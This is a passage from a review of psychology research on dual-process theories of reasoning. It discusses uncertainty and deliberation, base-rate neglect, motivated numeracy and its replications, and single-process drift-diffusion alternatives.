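Newman and Thompson (2023), in *Not feeling right about uncertainty monitoring*, argue that De Neys has reinvented part of this account, since uncertainty is much the same as a weak feeling of rightness. They add that the feeling doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct, so it can start deliberation even if only deliberation could produce the correct answer. De Neys replies that this doesn't explain why the feeling is weaker on conflict problems when nothing outside the person signals a mistake, so some competing answer must already be causing the doubt.

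The reply is convincing for conflict problems, but people also hesitate when a single answer comes slowly, and how easily an answer comes to mind explains that hesitation at least as well as conflict does. The two sides are closer than the exchange suggests, because Thompson had already listed conflicting answers as one source of a weak feeling of rightness, and De Neys's model treats a single weak intuition as a reason to deliberate.

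Newman and Thompson disagree with De Neys more clearly about the feeling that something is wrong. They point out that people who don't know the capital of Botswana can still be certain that it isn't Edinburgh. They also cite firefighters who suddenly sense danger and leave a building at once. De Neys would treat an answer that feels wrong as a weak intuition, which produces high uncertainty and then deliberation. This fits someone who knows that Sydney is not the capital of Australia and tries to remember what is, but not the firefighters, who act without stopping to think. De Neys could say that "get out" is a strong intuition, but that would be choosing the intuition's strength to fit the outcome.

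### Learned caution and emotion

Uncertainty might make people more cautious without starting a separate kind of thinking. *Learning how to reason and deciding when to decide* (Braem, Held and colleagues, 2023) describes a decision as a build-up of evidence for each option until one reaches a boundary. For example, someone choosing between a plane and a train may lean towards the plane out of habit, while a wish to limit environmental damage adds support for the train more slowly. If the boundary is low, the person picks the plane before the slower consideration has much effect. Uncertainty raises the boundary, which gives that consideration more time to affect the choice. People learn from experience how much doubt should make them wait, and for how long.

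In this account, uncertainty is still the trigger, but it makes a person wait longer before answering instead of starting to deliberate. Waiting longer could plausibly help someone choose between two trays, but it is less obvious how it would help with 220 × 30, where a person has to multiply 22 by 3, remember 66 and add two zeros. Braem and colleagues allow that uncertainty may also redirect attention, bring in learned strategies or split a problem into parts. With those additions, the process they describe looks much more like what other psychologists call deliberation.

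Cortial, Prado and Caparos argue in *Reconceptualizing Metacognitive Experience in Dual‐Process Reasoning* that feelings of rightness, error and uncertainty are emotional, and that theories of reasoning have not taken this seriously enough. De Neys accepts that uncertainty can upset or excite people but sees no evidence that it has to do so before they deliberate. To settle this, researchers would need to change how people feel without changing the strength of the competing answers.

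### What deliberation does once it starts

The traditional picture of System 2 is of a corrector that replaces a wrong intuition with the right answer. In *Defining deliberation for dual-process models of reasoning* (2025), De Neys argues that deliberation has several functions:

- *Response control* includes holding back an answer, such as "large tray", that would otherwise win.
- *Response generation* means producing a new answer, for example by working through 220 × 30.
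- *Response justification* means finding reasons for an answer, which may be one the person has already chosen.
- *Regulation* presumably means managing the thinking itself, such as deciding to give a hard problem more time.

There is good evidence that people sometimes deliberate to justify an answer they already have. In the bat-and-ball studies by Bago and De Neys, people often struggled to explain a correct first answer but could usually explain a correct answer they gave after deliberating. Many of them had already reached that answer before deliberating, and deliberation gave them an argument for it.

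In De Neys's model, people stop deliberating when they are sure enough, whether or not they are right, so the same process can also strengthen a wrong answer. Take the person for whom "large tray" has a strength of 0.7 and "small tray" 0.6. If they think of a plausible reason to prefer the large tray, such as its nine chances to win, its strength might rise to 0.9. Uncertainty then falls from 0.9 to 0.7, and deliberation ends with the person favouring the wrong answer more strongly than before.

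In the experiment by Stewart and colleagues, rethinking improved accuracy only slightly. With the pointer at normal speed, students changed about 15% of their answers, but accuracy rose only from 62.7% to 63.1%. Each argument had only two possible answers, so the changes from right to wrong must have almost cancelled out those from wrong to right. With the slow pointer, accuracy rose by about 4 points, from 57% to 61%.

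Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether people have deliberated. Lee and Morewedge, psychologists who study anchoring, challenge the model with their finding that greater uncertainty did not lead people to correct their estimates more. De Neys replies that people may have used the extra thought to justify their existing estimates, and that researchers should also look at how long people took. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the model harder to refute, because both a corrected answer and an unchanged one can count as signs of deliberation. For a fair test, researchers would have to say in advance which problems will make people think for longer.

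## When does an intuitive cue override numerical evidence?

If cues explain errors, it should be possible to predict which problems people will get wrong. Dual-system theory implies that a cue will beat the numbers more often when:

- the cue is strong
- the numbers mean little until someone combines them
- the person doesn't know the rule or is weak with numbers
- time is short

The evidence is strongest for skill with numbers and weakest for time pressure. It also includes cases the list doesn't cover, such as people who understand the numbers and still go against them.

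### Knowing the odds and ignoring them

In *Conflict Between Intuitive and Rational Processing*, Denes-Raj and Epstein (1994) had people choose between two bowls of jelly beans and paid them $1 each time they drew a red one. When the large bowl held 9 red beans in 100 and the small bowl held 1 in 10, 61% chose the large bowl, which lowered their expected winnings by one cent per draw. When the large bowl held only 7 red beans, 40% still chose it, which lowered their expected winnings by three cents per draw.

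Someone who looked only at the count would have picked the large bowl both times, because 7 is still more than 1. The drop from 61% to 40% suggests that some people weighed the count against the proportion.

The participants said they knew the odds were against them but felt they had a better chance when there were more red beans. The arithmetic was easy. In this experiment, the intuitive cue overrode numerical evidence that people had already understood, though they had little to lose by following it.

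The results were similar but less extreme when drawing a red bean meant losing $1. People then presumably avoided the bowl with more red beans even though it was safer, so a preference for big bowls can't explain their choices. Those who chose against the odds more often also reported gambling more in real life.

### Reading a two-by-two table

Other numbers are informative only in combination. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) described a fictional trial of a skin-rash cream and asked participants whether people who used it were more likely to get better or worse than those who didn't. Participants saw only the four counts in the first two columns below.

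| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Total | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 298 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 128 | 84% |

People who used the cream did worse than those who didn't, with 75% improving compared with 84%. The cream still seems to work, because the 223 users who improved are by far the largest number in the table. To check, a person has to add up each row, divide the number who got better by the total, and compare the two shares. If the cream had made no difference, about 249 of the 298 users would have improved, 26 more than did. A quicker method is to compare ratios. About three users got better for each one who got worse, compared with about five among non-users.

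Kahan and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Wasserman, Dorner and Kao for the finding that most people use one of two shortcuts instead:

- Reading across the top row, they see that 223 is more than 75, so most users got better. But most non-users got better too.
- Reading down the first column, they see that 223 is more than 107, so more users than non-users got better. But there were more than twice as many users.

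Both shortcuts start from the top-left cell, and neither uses the 21 in the bottom right. The top-left cell probably attracts attention because it counts the 223 people who used the cream and got better, which seems to answer the question directly. It also holds the largest number in the table, so the experiment can't show whether people respond to the cell's position or the number's size.

Kahan and colleagues chose the counts so that both shortcuts would lead to the wrong answer. They gave each of 1,111 American adults one of four versions. Two versions were about the cream, with the column headings swapped in one, and two were about gun control. Overall, 59% answered wrongly, compared with the 50% that random guessing would have produced, so something was drawing people towards the wrong answer.

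Skill with numbers made a large difference. Kahan and colleagues used a short set of word problems to measure *numeracy*, the ability and inclination to reason with quantitative information. Only 48% of people in the top half for numeracy answered the skin-cream question correctly, and the share reached 75% only in roughly the top tenth. This fits Lawson and colleagues' earlier finding that people who know a rule solve far more of the problems that require it. But the numeracy test included questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), so a high score may reflect a habit of checking answers as well as skill.

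### Making proportions visible

If people struggle because they have to combine the counts, they should do better when they can see the proportions. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, tested this with 1,000 American adults. Some saw the usual table, while others saw two lines of equal length, one for each group. Each line showed the share that improved in green and the share that got worse in red, so people could compare the groups without doing any division.

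People answered correctly 56% of the time with the lines and 43% with the table, a difference of 13 percentage points. The "75 percent greater accuracy" reported in the paper's summary is the increase in the *odds* of a correct answer, not in the percentage of correct answers.

The improvement supports the prediction, but 56% is still not much better than guessing. Many people also seem to have favoured the answer "decrease". Yu and Opfer's figures imply that a person of average numeracy and politics who saw the table was right about 55% of the time when the cream reduced rashes and 23% of the time when it increased them. For gun control, the figures were 62% when crime fell and 26% when it rose. The counts were the same in every version, so the arithmetic doesn't explain these differences.

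More numerate people did better than others when the correct answer was "increase" and worse when it was "decrease". This would happen if the least numerate people mostly answered "decrease" whatever the data, since they would then be right by default whenever that was the correct answer. Some may have assumed that creams and laws work as intended, or have picked the first option listed. The 13-point gain is therefore better evidence than the overall level of accuracy, which may partly reflect some participants' inattention.

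### Averages, spread and sample size

People also have to combine numbers when they compare two averages. Suppose a group of customers rates each of two products. Confidence that one product is really better should depend on the difference between the average ratings, on how much the ratings vary, and on how many people gave them. Statisticians combine these in the *t* statistic. For two groups of equal size and equal spread, it is:

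*t* = *D* ÷ (*s* × √(2/*n*))

Here *D* is the difference between the averages, *s* is the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the ratings vary) and *n* is the number of raters per product. With a difference of 0.5, a standard deviation of 1 and 8 raters per product, *t* is 1. Doubling the difference to 1, halving the standard deviation to 0.5 or quadrupling the raters to 32 would each double *t*, and so strengthen the evidence equally.

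In 2007 the psychologists Obrecht, Chapman and Gelman asked students how confident they were that one product was better than another. The students gave most weight to the difference in average ratings, less to the number of raters and very little to how much the ratings varied.

This order is what we would expect if people rely on whatever they can use without calculation. A higher average directly suggests a better product, while a standard deviation means little until someone compares it with the difference between the averages. But many people don't know what a standard deviation is, so they may neglect spread because they never learned the rule for using it rather than because a competing cue overrides it.

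### How lopsided must a base rate be?

Most recent studies of base rates use extreme numbers, such as 995 nurses and 5 doctors. These are hard to overlook, so people's sensitivity to them may be a poor guide to how they treat ordinary statistics. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Conflict Detection in Moderate Base-Rate Tasks*, gave 63 Chinese undergraduates less extreme numbers. In one problem, students judged whether a "creative" person drawn from a sample of 700 nurses and 300 writers was more likely to be a nurse or a writer.

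Students chose the larger group 10% of the time when the stereotype and the group sizes disagreed, compared with 98% when they agreed. In Bago and De Neys's 2017 experiment, which used more extreme group sizes (995 and 5), people chose the larger group 40% of the time when the two disagreed. The participants and procedures differed, but the contrast suggests that people follow the stereotype more often when the group sizes are less extreme.

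People may be right to follow an intuitive cue over numerical evidence. By Bayes' rule, "writer" is the better answer if creative people are more than about 2.3 times as common among writers as among nurses, which is quite plausible. The 90% who followed the stereotype were not clearly wrong, so Yang and colleagues avoid calling their answers errors.

Students who followed the stereotype were slower and less confident when the group sizes favoured the other answer. They took 5.0 seconds, compared with 3.6 seconds when the stereotype and group sizes agreed, and their confidence was 78% instead of 87%. The differences were similar whether the group sizes were 700 and 300, 70 and 30, or 7 and 3.

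Yang and colleagues interpret this lower confidence as a sign that people notice the conflict. But someone who weighed both kinds of evidence correctly would also be less confident when the two disagreed, so the size of the drop matters. If we read the students' ratings as probabilities, the odds in favour of their answers fell from about 6.7 to 1 to about 3.5 to 1, a factor of 1.9. Reversing a 70:30 split should change the odds by a factor of 5.4. Confidence ratings are only a rough substitute for probabilities, but on this reading the students noticed the numbers and gave them too little weight.

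*Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 41 to 45 people each. Participants estimated the probability that someone belonged to a group, and were told to use either their beliefs or the group sizes and ignore the other. Zhu and colleagues scored the estimates so that a higher number meant following the instruction more closely. The table shows how much that score fell when beliefs and group sizes pointed to different answers.

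| Group sizes | Told to use beliefs | Told to use group sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 995 and 5 | 19 points | 24 points |
| 700 and 300 | 9 points | 10 points |
| 70 and 30 | 9 points | 14 points |

The middle column shows how strongly the group sizes affected people who were trying to ignore them. A 70:30 split had about half the effect of an extreme one, so even a moderate base rate can influence people.

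Whether it does so by intuition is less certain, because participants had no deadline and plenty of time to deliberate. They typically took six or seven seconds to answer after the details had already been on the screen for several seconds. Zhu and colleagues recommend adding time pressure and a memory task in future studies.

People can also respond to a base rate without understanding it. Ball and Richardson (2025), in *Metareasoning*, describe four experiments with altered versions of the engineer problem. The full group contains 995 lawyers and 5 engineers, but the psychologists interview two randomly chosen lawyers and two randomly chosen engineers. Before anyone reads the description, an interviewee is equally likely to be a lawyer or an engineer, so the original numbers are irrelevant. Participants were still slower and less confident when the description conflicted with those numbers.

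The paper reporting the experiments attributes this to deliberation, in which people apply a familiar rule where it no longer holds. A simpler possibility is that 995 is itself an intuitive cue. Either way, responding to a large number does not prove that someone is reasoning about probability.

### When the numbers are unwelcome

Two of the tables in the study by Kahan and colleagues were about cities instead of patients. They used the same four counts as the skin-cream table to show how many cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns had more crime the following year, and how many had less. Read correctly, one table showed that crime was more likely to fall in cities with a ban than in cities without one, and the other showed that it was more likely to rise. Kahan and colleagues expected liberal Democrats to welcome the first result and conservative Republicans to welcome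 the second.

People of both parties did better when the correct answer suited their politics. Among those with low numeracy (three questions right), people whose side the data supported were 25 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly than people whose side the data contradicted. Among those with high numeracy (seven right), the gap was 45 points. Politics made no meaningful difference to how well people read the skin-cream tables.

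Kahan and colleagues call the underlying motive *identity-protective cognition*, a tendency to reach conclusions that fit the views of one's own group. Their account of what happens has three steps:

1. The top-left count suggests an answer.
2. If the answer is welcome, the person accepts it and stops.
3. If it is unwelcome, the person looks for a mistake. A numerate person can find it, while a less numerate one usually can't.

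The details fit this account. When the correct answer was welcome, high numeracy raised the chance of finding it by 32 percentage points among liberals and 21 among conservatives. When it was unwelcome, the gains were 11 and 3 points, neither distinguishable from zero. Low-numeracy partisans were less accurate than others even when the correct answer was welcome, which would not have happened if partisans had favoured their own side purely by reflex.

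Kahan and colleagues add that this behaviour may serve the individual well. One person's mistake about gun control has almost no effect on the law, but someone who holds an opinion their friends reject may lose those friends. The harm comes when a whole society reasons this way.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Researchers have repeatedly found that politics affects how people read such tables, but they have mostly failed to find that numeracy makes the effect larger. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, reported one of the earliest failures. In reply, the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017) raised the question of whether their study was a convincing replication. Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, repeated the experiment with about 3,000 people and found no general link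 between higher numeracy and a larger effect.

The result has sometimes depended on the topic or on how replication is defined. In Sweden, *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow* (Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) found that numeracy reduced political bias on a table about refugees and crime but increased it on one about gender quotas and company profits. *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning in a Western European Sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019) reports reproducing the effect but finding no extra polarisation among highly numerate people. Other researchers count that as a failed replication because the extra polarisation was what made the original finding surprising.

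Kahan and others had argued that the failures might come from small samples of volunteers who were not typical Americans. To meet this objection, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, used a panel that represents the US population, after checking with one of the original researchers that it was suitable. Their 2,355 participants each read a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes, with the same four counts as before.

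People were 9 points more likely to be right when the answer suited their politics. Numeracy improved accuracy by the same amount whether the answer was welcome or not. On gun control, the topic of the original study by Kahan and colleagues, the political gap was 19 points among less numerate people and 2 among more numerate people. The original study found the opposite pattern, but the difference between the two groups here was not statistically significant.

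Two more studies complete the table below. *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information* (Baker, Patel and colleagues, 2020) varied how hard the data tables were, and *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) used topics such as masks, vaccines and lockdowns.

| Study | Participants | Did politics affect the answers? | Did numeracy increase the effect? |
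|---|---|---|---|
| Kahan and colleagues | 1,111 Americans | Yes | Yes |
| Baker and colleagues | 1,202 people recruited online | Yes | No |
| Strömbäck and colleagues | About 1,200 Swedes | Yes | On gender quotas; the reverse on refugees |
| Maguire and colleagues | 1,114 Democrats and Republicans | No | There was no effect to increase |
| Stagnaro and colleagues | 2,355 Americans | Yes | No |
| Yu and Opfer | 1,000 Americans | Yes | No |

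The study by Stagnaro and colleagues deserves the most weight because it had twice as many participants as the original, a representative sample and a preregistered plan. The claim that numerate people are generally the most biased readers of political data is now hard to defend.

### Motive or prior belief?

Baker and colleagues point out that people whose answers fit their politics may be combining the table with what they already believe, rather than trying to protect their politics. This can be reasonable. Someone with good grounds for thinking that gun bans reduce crime shouldn't abandon that view because of one table.

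But the question was what the table showed, not whether gun bans work. People who answer from their general beliefs make the same mistake as those who call an argument valid because its conclusion is true. Baker and colleagues suggest training people to distinguish the two questions. If the political gap then disappeared, it would look more like people had misunderstood the task than like they were defending their side.

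Political identity and prior belief both seem to affect whether people read numerical evidence correctly. Stagnaro and colleagues separated the two by asking people for their positions on the topic before showing them the table. With those positions taken into account, people were still 8 percentage points more likely to be right when the answer suited their political side, and 6 points more likely when it matched their prior belief.

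Yu and Opfer give prior beliefs a larger role. They found no link between numeracy and political bias when they classified people by party and ideology. But when they used the opinions people had given beforehand, numeracy helped more if the data agreed with those opinions. The same was true of the skin cream data, where political loyalty can hardly be the reason. Yu and Opfer had not planned this analysis, so the result needs to be replicated.

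### Deliberation that takes sides

If deliberation simply corrects biased intuitions, bias should be smallest among those who are best at deliberating.

Kahan and colleagues agree that the cue comes first and that deliberation finds the correct answer when people use it, but they give a different reason for why people start deliberating. A numerate liberal and an equally numerate conservative can see the same table, be equally drawn to the number 223 and be equally able to check it, yet only one of them checks. The difference comes from their politics, not from the cue, the rule or the time available. Deliberation corrects the mistakes of those who use it, but because people deliberate selectively, their answers as a group become more biased.

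The failed replications don't entirely remove the difficulty. Baker and colleagues found that numerate people were more accurate overall but had the same political gap as everyone else. If that gap came from unexamined intuitions, numerate people should have a smaller one, because they are better at examining their intuitions.

Baker and colleagues also found the gap on easy tables. One of these gave the totals and showed that 20 of 30 patients improved with the cream and 15 of 30 improved without it. Baker and colleagues later realised that reading across the top row gave the right answer on every problem in the study, so even a careless reader had a good chance of being right. People still made more mistakes when the answer was politically unwelcome, and they spent an average of about a minute on each problem. Difficult arithmetic and lack of time therefore don't explain those mistakes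 well. Some people may have rejected the data or deliberately given the answer they preferred.

Time pressure can test which kind of thinking is responsible for the political gap. It should shrink the gap if partisans need deliberation to escape an unwelcome answer, and widen it if the gap comes from a quick emotional reaction. Strömbäck and colleagues gave half their participants 45 seconds per table and the rest unlimited time. The typical response took 32 seconds with the limit and 56 without.

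The 45-second limit lowered accuracy on both political tables but did not detectably change the political gap. It also didn't change how closely high numeracy was linked to bias. These results give little support to either explanation, although 45 seconds may have been long enough for people to deliberate, especially since they could read the description beforehand without a limit.

The loss of accuracy is also ambiguous, because Strömbäck and colleagues did not include tables where the shortcuts and the rule gave the same answer. They therefore couldn't tell whether hurried people relied more on the most obvious counts or just guessed more. The prediction that hurry strengthens the cue remains largely untested for two-by-two tables.

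Defenders of the default-interventionist model can allow for selective deliberation by including motives among the things that trigger deliberation. De Neys already accepts that motivation may affect the threshold in the uncertainty model. But once motives are included, predicting a person's errors requires knowing which answer the person would like to be true, as well as the problem itself.

### Is "cue strength" just another name for the error?

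If we call the "writer" stereotype a strong cue because people chose "writer", we can't then use its strength to explain their choice. The same circularity arises if we infer the strengths of the intuitions in De Neys's model from the answers they are meant to explain.

In studies of denominator neglect, people trying to draw a winning jelly bean are drawn to the bowl with more winning beans, even when a smaller proportion of its beans win. When people value human lives, they sometimes favour the proportion over the count. For instance, they may prefer a programme that saves 90 out of 100 people to one that saves 100 out of 1,000 (an invented example), though the second saves more lives. If researchers decide only after seeing the answers that the cue was the count in one case and the proportion in the other, no result can prove them wrong.

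One remedy is to commit to a prediction beforehand. For example, *Proportion dominance in valuing lives* predicts that a preference for higher proportions will be associated with intuitive thinking only when that preference violates the relevant standard. Kahan and colleagues took a similar approach, identifying the two shortcuts from earlier research and choosing the four counts so that both would fail.

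Researchers can also measure the cue in people who never see the full problem. Yang and colleagues asked 25 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each description (such as "creative") matched each group (such as writers), without telling them the group sizes. Ratings averaged 5.9 for the matching groups and 2.3 for the others. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, 33 people who did only the rating task gave corresponding averages of 6.0 and 3.5. These ratings show that the stereotypes existed independently of any neglect of base rates.

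Yang and colleagues also measured rule knowledge separately, with questions such as whether a dark-haired person from a group of 700 sailors and 300 journalists was more likely to be a sailor or a journalist. Hair colour doesn't distinguish the two, so the answer depends on the group sizes. Of the 63 students, 25 got all three such questions right and only one got them all wrong. Most of those who followed the stereotype in the conflict problems therefore knew at least something about using a base rate.

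Neither study reports whether the descriptions with the highest match ratings also produced the most neglect of base rates. That would be a stricter test, because strong neglect despite a weak match could count against the theory. It would still not show whether people were wrong to follow the stereotype. A rating of 5.9 means that "creative" fits writers well, but applying Bayes' rule requires knowing how much more common creative people are among writers than among nurses.

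## Are there two kinds of process or one?

According to dual-system theory, intuition and deliberation are different kinds of process, which is a stronger claim than that people sometimes think quickly and sometimes carefully. Some psychologists believe there is only one kind, which runs for a longer or shorter time or with different settings. If they are right, a deadline makes this single process finish early rather than keeping System 2 from correcting System 1.

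### Do the features occur together?

Critics began with the theory's long lists of paired features, such as fast and slow or unconscious and conscious. Keren and Schul (2009), in *Two Is Not Always Better Than One*, questioned both the logic of two-system theories and the evidence for them. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer (2011), in *Intuitive and Deliberate Judgments Are Based on Common Principles*, picked out three of Keren and Schul's objections. Speed and effort vary by degree, so there is no obvious point at which intuition becomes deliberation. The features don't reliably occur together. The two systems also don't seem to operate independently, as separate systems should.

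Six yes-or-no features can combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways. A strict version of the theory, in which the features always go together, would require every judgement to fall into one of only two of those combinations.

Evans and Stanovich reply that no theorist predicts that the features of each kind of process always occur together, and that hardly any theory in psychology could pass such a test. In their view, it is enough that one feature always separates the two kinds, mainly the need for working memory, and that the other features are correlated with it. They attribute differences of degree to how carefully people deliberate.

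In *The Insidious Number Two* (2018), the psychologists David Melnikoff and John Bargh consider whether a process is conscious, efficient, intentional and controllable, and argue that nobody has shown even a correlation between these four features. One of their examples, quoted in the blog post *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, is the answer "10 cents" coming to mind in the bat-and-ball problem. People can't control which answer comes to mind first, which suggests System 1. But the thought is also intentional, since it occurs only to someone trying to solve the problem.

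Evans, Stanovich, De Neys and two colleagues answered that the theory needs only its defining feature. Melnikoff and Bargh responded that a feature correlated with nothing else can't be used to make predictions. They also quoted several of the five describing System 1 as fast, long after supposedly dropping lists of such features.

The criticism matters for research on hurried judgement because a deadline limits time, not working memory. The prediction that hurry increases bias therefore depends on deliberation being slow, which Evans and Stanovich treat as typical but not essential. They do have reason to expect slowness, because working memory holds little and handles one thing at a time, so thinking that relies on it will usually take longer. This predicts a difference in speed but not its size.

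### The same rule, fast or slow

Kruglanski and Gigerenzer propose that all judgements follow rules of the form "if this cue, then this judgement", and that intuitive and deliberate judgements often follow the same rules. For example, to catch a high ball, players fix their gaze on it and adjust their running speed to keep the angle of their gaze constant, mostly without thinking. Sailors learn the same rule and apply it deliberately when they judge that a boat that stays at a constant angle is on a collision course with theirs.

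A rule can also become automatic with practice. In studies that Kruglanski and Gigerenzer cite, experienced golfers played worse when they had to focus on their swing, while novices played better. Experienced handball players made better decisions with no time to think than after inspecting a scene for 45 seconds.

On this view, whether people use a rule depends on how hard it is to apply. People who lack attention or motivation are left with the easy rules, and presumably so are people who lack time. A stereotype is usually easier to apply than Bayes' rule, so time pressure would increase bias, as dual-system theory predicts. But the effect should disappear or reverse when the statistical rule is the easier one. Bobadilla-Suarez and Love found something similar with two simple heuristics. Changing the display reversed which one people could still follow within two seconds.

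Evans and Stanovich accept that rules can describe both intuition and deliberation, but deny that this makes them the same process. A pocket calculator and a child both follow the rules of multiplication, yet they work quite differently. Evans and Stanovich also concede that a conflict between belief and logic shows only that two things influence an answer, and that these need not be two separate processes.

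Evans and Stanovich therefore rely on the experiments with deadlines and memory tasks, and on two other kinds of evidence. In brain-imaging studies, areas of the right prefrontal cortex associated with self-control are active when people judge an argument by its logic instead of its believability. People can also usually explain a correct answer, but Evans and Stanovich know of nobody who has given belief bias as the reason for a wrong one.

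In the imaging results, activity in a control region could mean that a second process has started, or that people are making a single process wait for more evidence. Being able to explain an answer also doesn't show that a second process produced it, since people can find their reasons after they have chosen.

### Is the question worth settling?

De Neys (2021) takes neither side in *On Dual- and Single-Process Models of Thinking*, arguing that no good evidence decides the matter and that the answer would be irrelevant to psychologists even if they had it. Both sides agree that intuition and deliberation differ somehow. They disagree about whether the two differ enough to count as separate kinds, and no measurement can determine how much is enough. The answer also wouldn't predict anything about how intuition and deliberation interact.

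Dewey, in *Commentary on De Neys (2021)*, objects that psychologists generalise by sorting processes into types, so they can't be indifferent to how many types there are. Dewey suggests comparing the procedures that people carry out instead of features such as speed. The dividing line would be the moment when someone who has detected a conflict brings extra mental resources to bear. Dual-system theorists would then have to show two things:

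- The extra resources arrive all at once, as when a signal crosses a threshold.
- The procedures that people use before and after that moment differ in interesting ways, for example in how much effort they take.

Critics could refute the theory by showing that the resources increase gradually, or that much the same procedures run before and after the change. The dispute is therefore about more than wording. De Neys's uncertainty threshold would fit an all-or-nothing change, while a gradual change fits the account by Braem and colleagues, in which doubt makes people wait for more evidence.

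The proposal still lets people disagree about which differences are interesting. Dewey also suspects that researchers will need evidence from the brain as well as studies of behaviour.

### One process with a head start

In *Unifying theories of reasoning and decision making*, Hayes, Stephens and Dunn (2023) see little reason to keep the distinction between intuition and deliberation. They suggest treating a reasoning problem like any other decision based on several cues, and explaining it with existing models of decision-making.

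One of the best known is the *drift-diffusion model*, in which a person collects noisy evidence until it favours one answer strongly enough. The model represents the accumulated evidence as a point on a line, with the correct answer at +*a* and the wrong answer suggested by the cue at −*a*. The point drifts towards the correct answer at an average rate *v*, but noise makes it wander. The person gives whichever answer the point reaches first.

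Hurried people settle for less evidence, so *a* is smaller and both answers are closer. A cue can act before the person considers any evidence, by moving the starting point, *x*₀, towards one of the answers. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 after one unit of time, the probability of a correct answer is:

*P*(correct) = [1 − exp(−2*v*(*x*₀ + *a*))] ÷ [1 − exp(−4*va*)]

Here exp(*y*) means the number 2.718… raised to the power *y*. The table uses *v* = 0.5 throughout.

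| Starting point | Unhurried (*a* = 2) | Hurried (*a* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No cue (*x*₀ = 0) | 88% correct | 73% correct |
| Conflict problem (*x*₀ = −0.5) | 79% correct | 46% correct |
| No-conflict problem (*x*₀ = +0.5) | 94% correct | 90% correct |

Time pressure lowers accuracy by 33 percentage points on the conflict problem but only 4 on the no-conflict problem, so the accuracy gap between them roughly triples. The cue's strength is unchanged, but its head start covers half the distance to the wrong answer when people hurry, up from a quarter when they take their time.

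A growing gap therefore doesn't show that hurry has stopped System 2 from intervening, because a single process can produce the same result.

The effect of hurry depends on how the cue works. Suppose the cue changes the evidence instead of the starting point, so that *v* is 0.3 on conflict problems and 0.7 on no-conflict problems. Hurry then lowers accuracy from 77% to 65% on conflict problems and from 94% to 80% on no-conflict problems, so the gap between them shrinks slightly. If the cue were strong enough to make *v* negative on conflict problems, thinking longer would make people less accurate on them.

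Some researchers treat the starting point as a measure of intuition. Hu, Leppänen and Franco (2025), in *Intuition in Decision Making*, asked 122 people to accept or reject 200 gambles, each with an equal chance of winning one amount or losing another. People who scored high on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) made better choices and, by this measure, relied more on intuition. That contradicts the usual idea that they do well by holding intuition back.

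The result depends on how well the starting point measures intuition, and other researchers have taken it to reflect expectations or learned associations. If the starting point is intuition and collecting evidence is deliberation, the model also begins to resemble the default-interventionist one, and whether it contains one process or two becomes partly a matter of naming.

### What a fast answer shows

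The same model predicts how long people take. In the unhurried conflict problem above, wrong answers take 2.4 units of time on average and correct ones 3.6. In the no-conflict problem, these times are reversed. Someone who saw only the times for the conflict problem might easily conclude that the wrong answers came from intuition and the correct ones from deliberation.

People also decide faster when they clearly prefer one option. In 2015 Ian Krajbich and colleagues used this to criticise studies that had inferred from response times whether people are intuitively selfish or generous. If an experiment's payoffs make selfishness attractive to most people, selfish choices will tend to be faster, and different payoffs can make generous choices faster. Krajbich and colleagues reproduced, removed and reversed the link between speed and selfishness by varying the payoffs.

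An answer given quickly is not necessarily intuitive. People who show strong belief bias tend to respond fast even without a deadline, but this may be because they find the conclusion's believability a clear reason to choose.

Experiments that impose a deadline avoid this problem, because the researcher, not the participant, sets the time limit. But they still can't show whether one process stopped early or a second process never started.

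### Models with two processes

In 2018 Adele Diederich and Jennifer Trueblood published models of this kind for risky choice, in which two processes, intuition and deliberation, both contribute to a person's preference as it develops. In one version, intuition shapes the preference first and deliberation then takes over. They tested the models on the one-second framing data from Guo and colleagues, and one of the two-process models explained the choices and response times better than either of two single-process models.

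That is some of the best evidence for two processes, since it comes from comparing precise versions of both views. However, it doesn't rule out every one-process account. Roberts and colleagues found that hurried people often look at just one of the two options. If people read the wording first and consider the odds later, the evidence they weigh could change direction partway through a single process.

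Carlos Alós-Ferrer's model, also from 2018, has an automatic process and a more controlled process, and either may determine any given answer. It predicts that mistakes will be faster than correct answers when the two processes favour different options, and slower when they favour the same one. But a single process with a head start predicts this too, as the times of 2.4 and 3.6 units show.

Economists have described a similar mixture without modelling time. In Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, the probability of choosing option *x* from a set of options is:

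*P*(*x*) = (1 − *α*) × *w*(*x*) ÷ (sum of all the *w*'s) + *α* × [1 if *x* is the best option, otherwise 0]

With probability *α*, System 2 decides and picks the best option. Otherwise System 1 decides, and each option's chance of being chosen depends on its appeal, *w*. With two options, this is the same as the earlier algebra for hurried judgement, with *α* in place of *d*.

The model does make distinctive predictions. Take three options that System 2 ranks X, Y, Z from best to worst, but whose intuitive appeal is 1, 2 and 8. If *α* is 0.4, people choose:

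- X over Y 60% of the time: 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/3
- Y over Z 52% of the time: 0.4 + 0.6 × 2/10
- X over Z only 47% of the time: 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/9

X is usually chosen over Y, and Y over Z, yet Z is usually chosen over X. Neither system could produce this cycle alone, because System 2 would always follow its ranking and System 1 would usually choose the more appealing option.

Masatlioglu and Vu report that their model fits data on choices between earlier and later rewards better than several standard models of choice. A good fit would support a mixture but wouldn't identify its components. As they point out, the formula also describes someone who sometimes remembers the best option and otherwise chooses by appeal, or someone who sometimes follows a recommendation.

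### Telling the models apart

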